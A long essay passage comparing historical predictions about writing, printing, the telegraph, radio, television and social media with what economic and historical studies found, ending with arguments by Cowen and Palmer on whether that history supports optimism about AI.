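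Johannes Trithemius, the abbot of Sponheim in Germany, made a calmer case in *In Praise of Scribes* (1492). He expected parchment to last a thousand years but doubted that printed paper would last more than two hundred. He also argued that copying kept monks from idleness and fixed scripture in their minds, which is close to what Thamus said about practising one's memory. And since printers would never print everything, somebody had to copy the rest. Trithemius had the book printed two years later. This was broadly consistent with his argument, because he used printed books himself and objected only to monks giving up copying.

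The media theorist Jeff Jarvis, interviewed in the World Economic Forum's *The Gutenberg Parenthesis*, says early readers distrusted print because anybody could publish a pamphlet and nobody could be sure where it came from. They put more trust in people they knew.

The authorities worried about heresy. In 1479 the pope gave the University of Cologne the power to punish people who printed, sold or read heretical books. In 1485 the archbishop of Mainz banned unapproved German translations, partly because he thought ordinary readers would misunderstand them. Socrates had made a similar complaint, that texts reach the wrong people. In 1515 Pope Leo X required approval for every new book, and the first Roman Index of banned books followed in 1559.

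These measures had little effect on the early growth of the trade. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) finds that before 1500 almost anyone with the money could become a printer, because the occupation was new and no guild's rules covered it. Money was the greater obstacle, since a full set of equipment cost four to ten years of a craftsman's wages. The archbishop could try to control what people printed in Mainz, but printers could move to another city.

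Scholars complained that there were too many books. Erasmus protested in 1526 that printers were filling the world with worthless ones and that the sheer number was bad for learning. In 1545 the Swiss naturalist Conrad Gessner, who was trying to list every book ever written in Latin, Greek or Hebrew, called the abundance confusing and harmful. But the Roman philosopher Seneca, who lived when every book was written by hand, had already warned that a large number of books is a distraction. People seem to make this complaint whenever there are more books than they can read.

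### Cheaper books and bigger cities

By 1500 printers had produced nearly eight million books, which Rubin says may be more than scribes had produced in the previous thousand years. *Charting the “Rise of the West”* (Buringh and Van Zanden, 2009) estimates book production in Western Europe over thirteen centuries. Our World in Data quotes its finding that Europeans produced some 3 million books in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts produced in the fourteenth century. Buringh and Van Zanden adjusted their figures for places and periods that left fewer records, and Our World in Data's *Manuscript production per century, 6th to 15th century* notes that they consider the results conservative.

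Gutenberg's press doesn't explain all of this. Buringh and Van Zanden put average growth at around 1% a year, so output doubled about every seventy years, and they describe medieval book production as already dynamic. They think the rise after 1450 probably came from lower prices and higher literacy. That is an interpretation of long trends, drawing on the growth of towns, universities and monasteries, and they could not compare Europe with and without the press.

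It would also be circular to use their literacy figures to show that books taught people to read. Baselight's *Charting The "Rise Of The West"*, a data page based on the paper, explains that they calculated book consumption per head and converted it into a literacy rate using book prices and the assumption that a 1% fall in price raises consumption by 1.4%.

Book prices are better evidence that the press itself made a difference, since they fell by about two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* also lists the number of different titles a year and the variety of genres as things the press changed drastically.

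It is much harder to show that cheaper books made anyone richer. Economists have found no sign of the press in national figures for productivity or income. Dittmar looked at cities instead, 205 of which had a press by 1500. Most cities have no income figures, so he used population, reasoning that prosperous cities attracted migrants. Between 1500 and 1600, cities with presses grew 20 percentage points more than cities without them.

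Dittmar finds no significant difference in growth from 1400 to 1500 between cities with presses and cities without. If printers had just chosen cities that were about to boom, those cities would probably have been growing faster already. The advantage after 1500 is also about the same size when he allows for a city's population, university, harbour or river, and political institutions.

Dittmar also used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects whether a city got a press but has no other effect on its growth. He chose distance from Mainz. Printers made their type from an exact mixture of lead, tin and antimony, which they kept secret for decades, and most early printers had trained in Mainz or learned from someone who had. So a city close to Mainz was more likely to get a press, for reasons unrelated to its prospects. When Dittmar used only the differences in adoption that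 distance predicts, the estimated effect of a press rose to 78 percentage points. He repeated the test with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and none gave a significant result.

Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, argues that economists shouldn't rely on this method. By 1480 there were presses in more than 120 cities, across what are now twelve countries, so it's hard to believe that distance from Mainz still held anyone back in 1500. Nearby places also tend to be alike, so distance from almost anywhere will seem to explain something. Zhao simulated a country in which an outcome depended only on the distance from one random point, then tested whether the distance from a different random point appeared to matter. It did in 94% of 100,000 trials.

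Dittmar's tests with five other cities are a partial answer to this, but I'd put much more weight on the 20-point figure than on the 78-point one, because the smaller figure doesn't depend on distance from Mainz.

The smaller figure is an average, and nearly all of the advantage went to ports. Among cities without a port, the effect of a press was small and statistically insignificant. Only 16 of the ports in that comparison had a press by 1500. Dittmar attributes the ports' advantage to printers selling merchants what they needed for long-distance trade. The *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, the earliest known printed book of mathematics, was for young men going into commerce. Hundreds of manuals followed, covering currency conversion, interest, profit shares and double-entry bookkeeping. Filippo, Trithemius, Luther and the archbishop were arguing about souls and scripture, and as far as I know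 none of them discussed accounting.

Cities could also grow without life in them getting better. More people died in European cities than were born there, so the cities grew only because migrants kept arriving. Some of the growth may therefore have come at the expense of other places. Dittmar calculates that printing accounted for between 18% and 68% of European city growth in the sixteenth century, but this assumes that the presses took no growth away from cities without them.

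### Pamphlets and witch-hunting manuals

Luther's hope came true quickly. Between 1517 and 1520 he wrote 30 publications, which sold over 300,000 copies. Reformers wrote pamphlets of about eight pages that were cheap, easy to hide and suitable for reading aloud to people who couldn't read.

Rubin estimates that having a press by 1500 made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530, 44 points by 1560 and 29 points by 1600. The published version, *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2014), gives 29 points by 1600 as the minimum. In a simple comparison across Europe, cities with a press were, if anything, slightly less likely to convert, but printers preferred large cities, which differed from small ones in many other ways. Rubin allows for this, as well as for whether a city had a bishop or a university, whether it was free of princely rule, and how far it was from Wittenberg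 and Zurich, the two main centres of reform. Like Dittmar, he uses distance from Mainz as an instrument.

Zhao's objection is more serious here, because religion was even more clustered geographically than growth. She took another economist's analysis of which German cities became Protestant and replaced distance from Wittenberg with distance from 25 other places. Distance from all but one of them appeared to matter. Being closer to Rome, for example, appeared to make a city more likely to become Protestant.

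But her evidence on pamphlets makes print in general look more important. She cites an estimate of some ten million pamphlet copies between 1518 and 1530. When printers in several cities published the same pamphlet by Luther, editions more than 400 kilometres from Wittenberg appeared, on average, only about a month later than those nearer by. If pamphlets reached nearly everybody, cities without a press also got much of the benefit, and comparing cities with and without a press would miss most of what printing did. So Luther may have been right about the press even if nobody can reliably measure its effect.

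Print also helped spread a new theory of witchcraft. Europeans had believed in witches for centuries without hunting them on a large scale. In 1487, a friar named Heinrich Kramer published the *Malleus Maleficarum*, which described witches as members of a satanic conspiracy and told judges how to investigate, interrogate and convict them. Millar and Spinks (2026) explain in *The book that taught us to think of witches as women* that Kramer wrote it in fury after a failed trial, and that it fuelled 150 years of witch hunts. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them.

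There is some quantitative evidence that the book mattered. Across 553 cities in Central Europe, a city was more likely to begin holding witch trials if a nearby printer had recently published an edition of the *Malleus*. Trials in neighbouring cities had a similar influence, which makes sense if magistrates read about the new theory and then waited to see whether others would act on it. The study also includes data on bad weather, religious battles, trade routes and forms of city government, since each could have set off trials independently of books.

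That is weaker evidence of causation than a good instrumental variable would provide. Printers wanted to sell books, so they may have reprinted the *Malleus* where people were already worried about witches. Still, only a few theologians and inquisitors had held these ideas before, and it's difficult to see how hundreds of local magistrates would have learned them from handwritten copies.

Censorship did not stop Kramer's book. It came with a papal bull against witchcraft and an endorsement from the theologians of Cologne, whose university the pope had empowered to punish printers of heresy. The censors were looking for books that contradicted the Church, and Kramer presented his as a defense of it.

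### How the predictions turned out

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Writing will weaken memory (Thamus) | Probably right, but the loss mattered less than he thought |
| Writing will make people wiser (Theuth) | Right about what a society can know, less clearly about each reader |
| Print will ruin scribes (Filippo) | Right in the end, though hand-copying survived for over a century |
| Printed paper will not last (Trithemius) | Wrong: the British Library's catalogue of books printed before 1501 has almost 28,000 entries |
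| Print will spread heresy (the popes) | Right, by their own definition of heresy |
| Print will spread the Gospel (Luther) | Right, though it spread rival versions too |
| There will be too many books to cope with (Erasmus, Gessner) | Half right: nobody can read them all, but indexes, catalogues and reviews help |

People predicted the direct effects of printing fairly well. A machine that copies texts cheaply will obviously threaten scribes and spread whatever its owners want. People missed the effects that depended on how others would use the books. The table contains no predictions about merchants' arithmetic, a century and a half of witch-hunting, or the essay, the modern novel and the newspaper. Jarvis dates those last three to around 1600, some 150 years after Gutenberg.

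This isn't a reliable success rate, because the surviving predictions come from philosophers, clergy and scholars, who were literate and often had a stake in the outcome. Nobody recorded what ploughmen expected of the press, and later writers repeat the forecasts that proved right or laughably wrong.

Trithemius's fear was reasonable even though the printed books survived, because he had handled parchment that was centuries old and nobody in Germany had comparable experience with printed paper. The witch hunts raise a different problem. In 1450 nobody could have had a reasonable fear of a persecution set off by a printed legal manual, because nobody had thought of it. People can correctly assess every danger they have considered and still overlook a fatal one.

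### Who pays and who inherits

The economist Tyler Cowen and the historian Ada Palmer both use printing as a guide to AI. In *We are an information revolution species*, Palmer (2023) calls many moments of the print revolution "terrifying as well as good". These moments were often terrifying for one group of people and good for another, and the two groups sometimes lived centuries apart.

Printing changed very little in its first fifty years for most Europeans, who lived in the countryside and couldn't read. The winners were the merchants, lawyers, doctors and teachers who bought most of the books, and some poor people with unusual determination. Dittmar describes Thomas Platter, born in 1499, who wandered penniless around Europe, started school at 18, and worked as a rope maker to pay for his books. He taught himself Greek and Hebrew and became a wealthy schoolmaster, professor and printer.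 The losers included scribes who had no other trade.

The next fifty years were more violent. Perhaps 100,000 people died in the German Peasants' War of 1524–26, in which the rebels circulated their demands in print. But the worst came in the second century of printing. Witch trials peaked between about 1560 and 1630. The Thirty Years War, which grew out of the split between Catholics and Protestants, began in 1618 and killed or drove away as much as 30% of the population in north-eastern Germany. German cities with early presses grew more slowly than other German cities between 1500 and 1800, which Dittmar attributes to the war.

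So print benefited some of the people who lived through its arrival and harmed some of their descendants. Someone who bought a cheap schoolbook in 1490 may well have benefited more from the press than a great-great-grandchild caught between two armies in 1635. The large and widely shared gains came later still. Literacy rose dramatically in Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and Sweden over the following centuries, and modern science developed through printed books and journals.

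The press was at most a partial cause of both the religious wars and the gains in literacy and science that followed it. Europeans had fought over religion before they had the press, most recently in the Hussite wars of the 1420s and 1430s, and the rulers who fought the Thirty Years War had plenty of other motives. Mass literacy also needed schools, and science needed patrons, instruments and many clever people. Distant harms and benefits have to be counted by the same rule, so it would be inconsistent to credit the press with the Enlightenment but blame the wars entirely on bigotry.

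If everyone counts equally, whenever they live, I think printing did much more good than harm. Billions of people have lived since 1700 with better medicine, better tools and more to read. Even if the press deserves only a small share of the credit, that is a huge benefit to weigh against the dead of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. A person would have to give later generations very little weight to conclude otherwise.

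But a favourable total doesn't mean that everyone benefited. A patient who accepts a risky operation also stands to gain from it, whereas a woman whom a court burned in 1620, on the advice of a printed book, got nothing from the literacy of people in 1900. Economists sometimes call a change an improvement if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Here the winners could not have compensated the losers, because most of them were born after the losers had died.

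Even if printing was good for humanity over five centuries, people in 1450 may not have had reason to welcome it for themselves or for the children and grandchildren they cared about. This is easy to forget because everyone who now judges printing good on balance is one of its heirs.

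## What did people expect of the telegraph, broadcasting and the internet, and what followed?

Predictions about the telegraph, radio and the internet are easier to check than predictions about printing. Newspapers recorded what people expected, and economists can compare those expectations with daily prices, election results and experiments.

### Peace by cable

In August 1858 engineers finished laying a telegraph cable between Ireland and Newfoundland. News that had taken about ten days to cross the Atlantic by steamship could now arrive the same day.

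Many people expected the 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable to bring peace. Mystic Stamp's *This day in history* quotes the first message as including the words "on earth, peace and good will towards men". President Buchanan told Queen Victoria that he hoped for "a bond of perpetual peace and friendship" between their countries. American ministers preached joyful sermons on a psalm about words that travel to the end of the world, according to American Heritage's *1858 One Hundred And Twenty-five Years Ago* (1983). The organisers of a public celebration in Burlington, New Jersey, wrote to their speaker, the minister Cortlandt Van Rensselaer, that the cable was the greatest of the century's "triumphs of mind over matter".

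There was some sense in this hope. British and American diplomats signed a peace treaty in Belgium two weeks before the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, but the news was still at sea when the battle was fought, and the British suffered about 2,000 casualties.

Henry David Thoreau had already made fun of the enthusiasm in *Walden* (1854). He wrote that Americans were in a great hurry to build a telegraph from Maine to Texas, but that the two states might have nothing important to communicate. He guessed that the first news to reach America from a faster link with Europe would be that "the Princess Adelaide has the whooping cough".

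The first news dispatch by cable gave some support to both the optimists and the sceptics. According to a newspaper report in the Walt Whitman Archive, the New York papers all remarked on the coincidence that it was "a message of Peace". The dispatch announced a settlement between China and the European powers, but Britain and France were fighting China again within a year. It also reported that the King of Prussia was too ill to visit Queen Victoria, which is very close to Thoreau's joke about news of a royal illness.

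The *New York Tribune* expected the transatlantic cable company to earn at least 20% a year on its capital. The cable stopped working after three weeks, and *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (Steinwender, 2018) quotes a Boston newspaper that asked whether the whole thing had been a humbug. The fifth attempt produced a lasting connection on 28 July 1866.

Two days later the *New York Evening Post* predicted, more modestly, that the cable would "tend to equalize prices" in Europe and America. Steinwender tested this with cotton, which made up more than half of American exports. Merchants bought cotton in New York, shipped it to Liverpool and had to guess what it would sell for there. She collected prices in both cities for 604 working days, from a year before the cable to a year after it. The cable cut the age of Liverpool news on arrival in New York from about ten days to little more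 than one. The gap between the two cities' prices fell by 35% on average. The variance of the gap, a measure of how much it fluctuated, fell by 93%, and average daily exports rose from 460 bales to 632.

The American Civil War had ended only three months before these figures begin, so the market might have been calming down anyway. Steinwender addresses this by comparing times within the same year when news was newer or older. Before the cable, weather made some steamships faster than others, and afterwards the cable sometimes broke down. The gap varied more when the news was older.

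The 35% fall in the average gap is less impressive than it looks, because cotton became much cheaper. As a share of the New York price, the gap fell only from about 16% to 14%. Measuring the gap in pence is still reasonable, because most shipping costs depended on weight, and cheaper cotton can't explain a 93% fall in variance. Steinwender puts the gain at 8% of the annual value of American cotton exports, mostly because more cotton arrived when the mills wanted it.

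Nobody has comparable evidence on whether the telegraph promoted peace, but the historical examples give the optimists little support. Telegraph lines connected the American states in 1861, when Maine and Texas went to war on opposite sides. Later that year an American warship seized two Confederate envoys from a British steamer. The news took nearly three weeks to reach London, and the slow exchange of letters gave both governments time to calm down. In July 1870, by contrast, Otto von Bismarck shortened a telegram about a meeting between the Prussian king and the French ambassador so that it sounded like an insult, and gave it to the newspapers. France declared war six days later. Fast news can stop a war from continuing after peace has been agreed, but it can also spread an insult before people have had time to think.

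### German radio before and after January 1933

Guglielmo Marconi, the radio pioneer, predicted in 1912 that wireless would make war impossible by making it ridiculous. When broadcasting began in the 1920s, people hoped it would educate whole nations and help them understand one another. The BBC adopted the motto "Nation shall speak peace unto nation" in 1927. German stations offered concerts, poetry, plays and popular lectures.

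In August 1933 Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, claimed that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. Some historians have agreed with him, while others think propaganda added little to the other causes. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) tested the claim using two sudden changes in what Germans heard on the radio.

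Until 1929 German radio carried almost no politics. The democratic government then added political news that favoured its own side, and kept the Nazis and Communists off the air. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the same stations broadcast Nazi propaganda. Adena and colleagues calculated the signal strength in each place from the location and power of the transmitters and the shape of the land, then compared how the Nazi vote changed in places with better and worse reception.

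Radio hurt the Nazis while their opponents controlled it and helped them once they took it over. The party won 18.2% of the vote in September 1930, and Adena and colleagues estimate that it would have won 22.3% without radio. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasts, it won 43.9%, compared with an estimated 41.0% if radio had gone off the air in January.

A gain of 2.9 points in five weeks is large, especially since the campaign targeted poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. But it is far less than Goebbels claimed. The Nazis had gone from 2.6% of the vote in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932 with radio against them, and Hitler was already chancellor when he gained control of radio. The March election was also only partly free, because the government had arrested Communist leaders and Nazis were attacking Social Democrats' meetings. That would distort the estimate if the intimidation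 was worse in places with good reception. Reception had no apparent effect on outcomes from before the stations carried political news, which is some evidence against such a distortion.

Radio also mattered once the dictatorship was secure. In places with more exposure to it, more Jews were deported to concentration camps before 1942, mostly after denunciations by ordinary Germans, and residents sent more antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. The effect was strongest in places with a long history of antisemitism, which Adena and colleagues measured partly by whether the inhabitants had attacked Jews during the Black Death. In places with a sizeable Jewish community and no such history, exposure to the propaganda reduced both deportations and letters.

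### Two stations in Rwanda

Between April and July 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority led a genocide that killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Broadcasters on RTLM, a radio station the extremists had set up a year earlier, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to kill them.

Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much of the killing RTLM caused. Because Rwanda is hilly, one village might receive a station clearly while the next received nothing, for reasons that had little to do with how violent its people were likely to be. He calculated the share of each village that RTLM's signal reached and compared it with the number of people prosecutors later charged. They charged about 77,000 people in the category for militias and other organised groups, and 432,000 in the category for individual violence.

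Participation was 12–13% higher where RTLM coverage was one standard deviation greater, a typical difference between villages. Yanagizawa-Drott concluded that RTLM was responsible for about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the total. He attributed 6,000 additional militia members to reception in their own village and 16,000 to reception in neighbouring villages, which suggests that broadcasts persuaded some local leaders, who then recruited people nearby. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, had no effect.

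Other researchers doubt these numbers. The political scientist Scott Straus had already argued that RTLM's role was real but marginal. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, he points out that fewer than 10% of Rwandans owned a radio, though people could listen together, and that the station probably did not reach large parts of the country where killings happened. He compared the dates on which violence began in different areas with four possible maps of RTLM's coverage, and none fitted well.

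Gordon Danning attacks the 2014 study more directly in *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, published by FIRE, an American group that campaigns for free speech. He argues that reception is a poor measure of who listened. Rwandans gathered where the signal was good, and many farmed on slopes, where reception was better than in the valleys. One militia member used to listen on the roof of his shop and then climb down to tell a crowd what he had heard. Danning also removed radio reception from the statistical model and found that the model predicted violence almost as well without it.

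The point about listening is good, but the prediction test shows less than Danning suggests. Villages differed in many ways, so a factor that caused a tenth of the violence might hardly help predict which villages were worst.

A newer study, *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton, 2024), is harder to answer. It used more accurate measures of radio coverage and participation in the violence, and found no significant link between the two. It suggests instead that the broadcasts helped create a critical mass of people who began the violence in particular places.

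The figure of 51,000 therefore seems weakly supported. But the dispute is about how many ordinary people the station persuaded, not whether it did harm. RTLM's broadcasters named people and hiding places, and killers went after the people they identified. The international court that convicted the station's founders listed about ten such cases.

After the Rwandan genocide, a new government used radio to try to reconcile the two ethnic groups. In *Erasing Ethnicity?*, Blouin and Mukand (2019) studied the effects of Radio Rwanda, the state station, on 438 people in 52 villages. Hills blocked the signal in some villages, so they could compare villages with and without reception. When choosing partners for a shared task, people in villages with reception were 15.6 percentage points more likely to pick someone from the other group. In a game where players privately decided how much money to entrust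 to someone, villagers with reception offered 47% more to members of the other group.

People may have been pretending, since Rwanda's government jails people for showing ethnic hatred and has informers in the villages. To test this, Blouin and Mukand had some people play the trust game in public. Where there was no radio reception, people's offers were more than 25% higher in public than in private, which suggests they were putting on a show. In places with reception, public and private offers were about the same. This is good evidence that attitudes really changed, although the sample is small and villagers may not have believed the private game was private.

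### Television, the web and the Arab Spring

The American broadcaster Edward R. Murrow said in 1958 that television could teach, illuminate and even inspire, but only if people were determined to use it that way. *Sesame Street*, which began in 1969 to prepare poor children for school, was one such use. Many American homes could not receive the channel that carried it. *Early Childhood Education by Television* (Kearney and Levine, 2019) found that children who were under school age when the show began were more likely to keep up with their year at school if they lived where reception was good. But television also drew people away from newspapers and radio, which covered politics more fully. *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) compared places that got television at different times, and attributed to television between a quarter and a half of the fall in American turnout since the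 1950s.

The hopes for the internet were grander. In 1996 John Perry Barlow, a former lyricist for the Grateful Dead, told the world's governments that they had no authority in cyberspace, where people would build a more humane and fair civilisation. Nicholas Negroponte of MIT predicted in 1997 that children who grew up with the internet would not know what nationalism was. People had hoped for much the same from the Atlantic cable 140 years earlier.

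The Arab Spring seemed to confirm some of these hopes. In January 2011 protesters who had organised partly on Facebook filled Egypt's squares, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February. Wael Ghonim, a Google manager who ran one of the main protest pages, said that giving people the internet was enough to liberate a society. Two and a half years later the army was back in power, and by 2015 Ghonim said he had been wrong. Syria, Libya and Yemen fell into civil war. Of the countries whose rulers lost power in 2011, only Tunisia became a democracy, and its president dissolved parliament in 2022.

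It is also unclear how much Facebook contributed to Mubarak's fall. The Egyptian government cut off almost all internet access on 28 January, and the protests grew anyway. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) provides better evidence from Russia, where it studied VKontakte, a network like Facebook, during the protests over the 2011 election. The network spread first to the home towns of students who had been at university with its founder, so some cities had more users early on for reasons unrelated to politics. A 10% increase in users made a protest 4.6% more likely and increased the number of protesters by 19%. Yet the network also seems to have increased support for the government, so it helped people who were already angry to find one another rather than making more people angry.

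Social media can help protesters fill a square, but it doesn't provide what is needed to govern afterwards, including political parties, courts and an army that obeys civilians.

In richer democracies, the main worry is that social media makes people hate their political opponents. The largest experiments were run on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. In one of them, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed instead of the one chosen by Meta's algorithm. Those users spent less time on the platforms, but after three months their political attitudes had not measurably changed. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) objected that Meta had temporarily altered its ordinary feed during the study to reduce misinformation, so the study compared the chronological feed with a Facebook feed that had less misinformation than usual.

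Two later experiments on X (formerly Twitter) did find effects. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of more than 1,200 people during the 2024 election campaign. After ten days, this had changed their feelings about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several issues, including the criminal investigations of Donald Trump, but those who switched away from it did not become less conservative.

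That asymmetry may explain why the Meta experiment found no effect. X's algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after it was turned off. If something similar happened on Facebook, turning off the algorithm in 2020 could not have undone its earlier effects. But the X experiment did not find that people became more hostile to the other party, so the evidence that an algorithm shifted opinions on one platform is stronger than the evidence that algorithms have increased hostility between parties across whole countries.

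### Is social media making people unhappy?

Experiments with adults point to a small harm from social media. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott and colleagues, 2025) reports on people who were paid to leave Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. Those who left Facebook improved by 0.06 standard deviations on a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who left for only one week. An improvement of that size would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 people past about two others. The improvement for Instagram was 0.04 standard deviations.

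A study of Facebook's early years found a slightly larger figure. The site opened to one American college after another between 2004 and 2006, and *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared students at colleges that got it earlier and later. Its arrival worsened mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. At the time, the site had no short videos and hardly anyone used it on a phone, so the result may have little bearing on TikTok.

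The fiercest dispute is over whether phones and social media harm teenagers. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that they are a major cause of the rise in teenage depression since about 2012. Critics such as the psychologist Candice Odgers reply that most studies find small or mixed associations, and that teenagers may turn to their phones because they are unhappy. University of Manchester researchers who followed 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 for three school years reported in January 2026 that heavier social media use did not predict later anxiety or depression.

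Haidt's best reply is that studies of individuals miss what happens when everybody has a phone. A girl who quits Instagram alone may be left out because her friends still use it. Bursztyn and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found signs of this among American college students. On average, students wanted payment to give up TikTok or Instagram on their own, but would pay to have everyone at their college, including themselves, give it up together. This shows that many users would prefer a world without the product, but not that the product made them depressed. Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s, which took effect in December 2025, is a better test of Haidt's claim than any experiment on individuals, if teenagers obey it.

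### The Sisyphean cycle

Parents had similar worries about radio. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. She compared these children to alcoholics. Many parents today would be glad to see their children listening to a radio play instead of using their phones.

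Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, begins with Preston's study. Sisyphus, in Greek myth, had to push a boulder up a hill for ever, and it rolled down again each time he neared the top. Orben, a psychologist, thinks that research on new media is like this, and she describes four stages:

1. A new technology takes up more and more of children's time, and people blame it for whatever already worries them about the young.
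2. Politicians gain attention by promising to act, but leave scientists to find the answers.
3. Scientists start again from the beginning.
4. Their answers come too slowly to guide policy, and a newer technology draws everyone's attention away.

Comic books went through the cycle in the 1950s. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed them for juvenile delinquency, Senator Estes Kefauver made his name partly by investigating them, and restrictions followed. Teenagers remained aggressive, and people later blamed television and video games for it.

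Scientists start again with each new technology because they study each one separately. Those paid to find out whether radio harms children begin by looking for one effect on all children. Over the years they learn that the effects depend on the child, the programme and the reasons for listening, and that troubled children may be more likely to seek out radio. By then television has arrived, and a new group of researchers asks the same question about it. Because the findings about radio weren't part of a general theory, nobody knows which of them apply to television. Orben wants theories that carry over from one technology to the next, for example by comparing the activities that each one makes possible. She also recommends that researchers study what sets a technology apart, such as the indirect way people communicate on social media, rather than the technology as a whole.

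People often cite this history to make new fears look foolish. *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), a podcast from the technology think tank ITIF, introduces Orben's work by describing "generations of fear mongers" who blamed new technologies for society's ills. People who call fear of AI the latest panic are making the same argument.

Orben's paper doesn't support that conclusion. In her account, panics end because something newer comes along, not because research has shown that the old technology was safe. Interest in radio's effects on children faded when television arrived, so the absence of worry about radio dramas now is weak evidence that they were harmless. She also writes that it is "just a matter of time" before somebody invents a truly harmful technology, if they haven't already. She wants to fix the cycle partly so that society can recognise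 such a technology quickly.

Recurring panics show that people will be alarmed about a new medium whether or not it is dangerous. Their alarm is therefore poor evidence of danger, but it is not evidence of safety either.

The history of radio also shows that people can worry about the wrong thing. While American parents in the 1930s worried about their children hearing crime dramas, German stations were helping Hitler win votes and turn people against their Jewish neighbours. The fears about children were overblown, but it would have been a serious mistake to dismiss all fear of radio for that reason.

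### Why the same medium did opposite things

Radio reduced the Nazi vote in Germany in 1930 but increased it in 1933. Rwandans heard calls for genocide on the radio in 1994 and calls for unity a few years later. In both countries, different people had taken control of radio, but the technology had changed little.

The German comparison is stronger than the Rwandan one because it covers the same stations and listeners, measured in the same way, within three years. Rwanda had been through a civil war and a change of regime, and the two studies there measured different things, so control of the radio was only one of many differences between 1994 and the later period.

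Mobile internet shows a similar pattern on a much larger scale. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) combined maps of mobile coverage with surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries. When fast mobile internet arrived, approval of the government fell, partly because people learned about corruption. Approval fell only where the government did not censor the internet, and it fell more where the government censored newspapers and television. In Europe, the gains went to populist parties. So free information helped people recognize bad governments, but it didn't guarantee that they would replace them with better ones.

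President Bill Clinton joked in 2000 that China's attempt to control the internet was like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall, but China succeeded. Russia took control of an existing social network, VKontakte. Its founder, Pavel Durov, left the company in 2014 after refusing, by his account, to give the security services data about Ukrainian protesters. Businessmen friendly to the Kremlin took over, and Russian police have since prosecuted people for their posts on the site, which had helped bring out protesters in 2011.

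Who controls a medium explains only some of its effects. Nazi propaganda backfired where listeners were not inclined to believe it. Some effects depend less on the message than on what people stop doing when a medium takes up their time. Television lowered voter turnout in America without anyone intending it to, and a teenager who scrolls until two in the morning loses sleep whoever owns the app. Control matters most when people use a medium to persuade others or to organise.

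That makes the long-run effects of such a medium hard to foresee, even for someone who understands the technology perfectly. A German democrat in 1930 had good reason to be glad that the government ran political broadcasting and kept the Nazis off the air. In 1932 Chancellor Franz von Papen's government removed the remaining private shareholders and put the stations under full state control, and a few months later control passed to Hitler.

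## How far does the comparison with earlier media carry over to AI?

Hardly anyone would give up writing, printing or radio in order to undo the harm that people did with them. Many people take this as a reason for optimism about AI. Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. Writing, printing, broadcasting and other new media frightened people when they arrived.
2. These media did great harm but even greater good, and people who knew the whole story would choose them again.
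3. AI is like them in the ways that matter.
4. So AI will probably do more good than harm, and it makes sense to be hopeful about it.

The comparison with earlier media is an argument for optimism, which hope doesn't require. Its first premise is meant only to show that alarm about new media is common and so proves little. The second is convincing for printing, though it's too early to say whether people will be glad of social media. Most of the dispute is about the third.

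### Four versions of the comparison

Tyler Cowen makes the boldest version of the comparison in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He admits that the printing press brought the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and perhaps the Wars of Religion, but says it also made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible. He says anyone redoing world history would take the press "in a heartbeat". He also thinks people were right to go ahead with fire, even though it can burn everything down. He expects AI to upset many people's fortunes, but thinks the good will considerably outweigh the bad.

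Cowen also says that nobody at the start of printing had any real idea where it would lead. This is compatible with predicting that AI will turn out well. An insurer can predict fairly well how many of its customers' houses will burn down without knowing which ones. The prediction about AI is harder to support, though, because Cowen has only a handful of very different inventions to go on, while an insurer has records of thousands of similar houses.

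He has since predicted, in a keynote summarised in *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), that "human bottlenecks" would limit AI's effect on economic growth to about half a percentage point, raising it from 2% a year to 2.5%. The economy would then double in about 28 years instead of 35. He still opposes slowing AI down, and in March 2026 The Free Press published his argument that the government shouldn't do it, because America's enemies won't.

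Palmer's version depends more on what people do. In her view, people have lived through one information revolution after another for twenty generations, so another one is not abnormal. She thinks the harm comes from how people choose to introduce the technology. Artists and actors were already struggling before AI, partly because copyright mainly serves monopolies, and she compares AI to an elixir poured into a leaky cup that people should fix. She welcomes people's fear because it means they are ready to act, for instance by building safety nets for those who lose their work. She says dystopia is certain only if people decide it is unavoidable and stop trying to prevent it.

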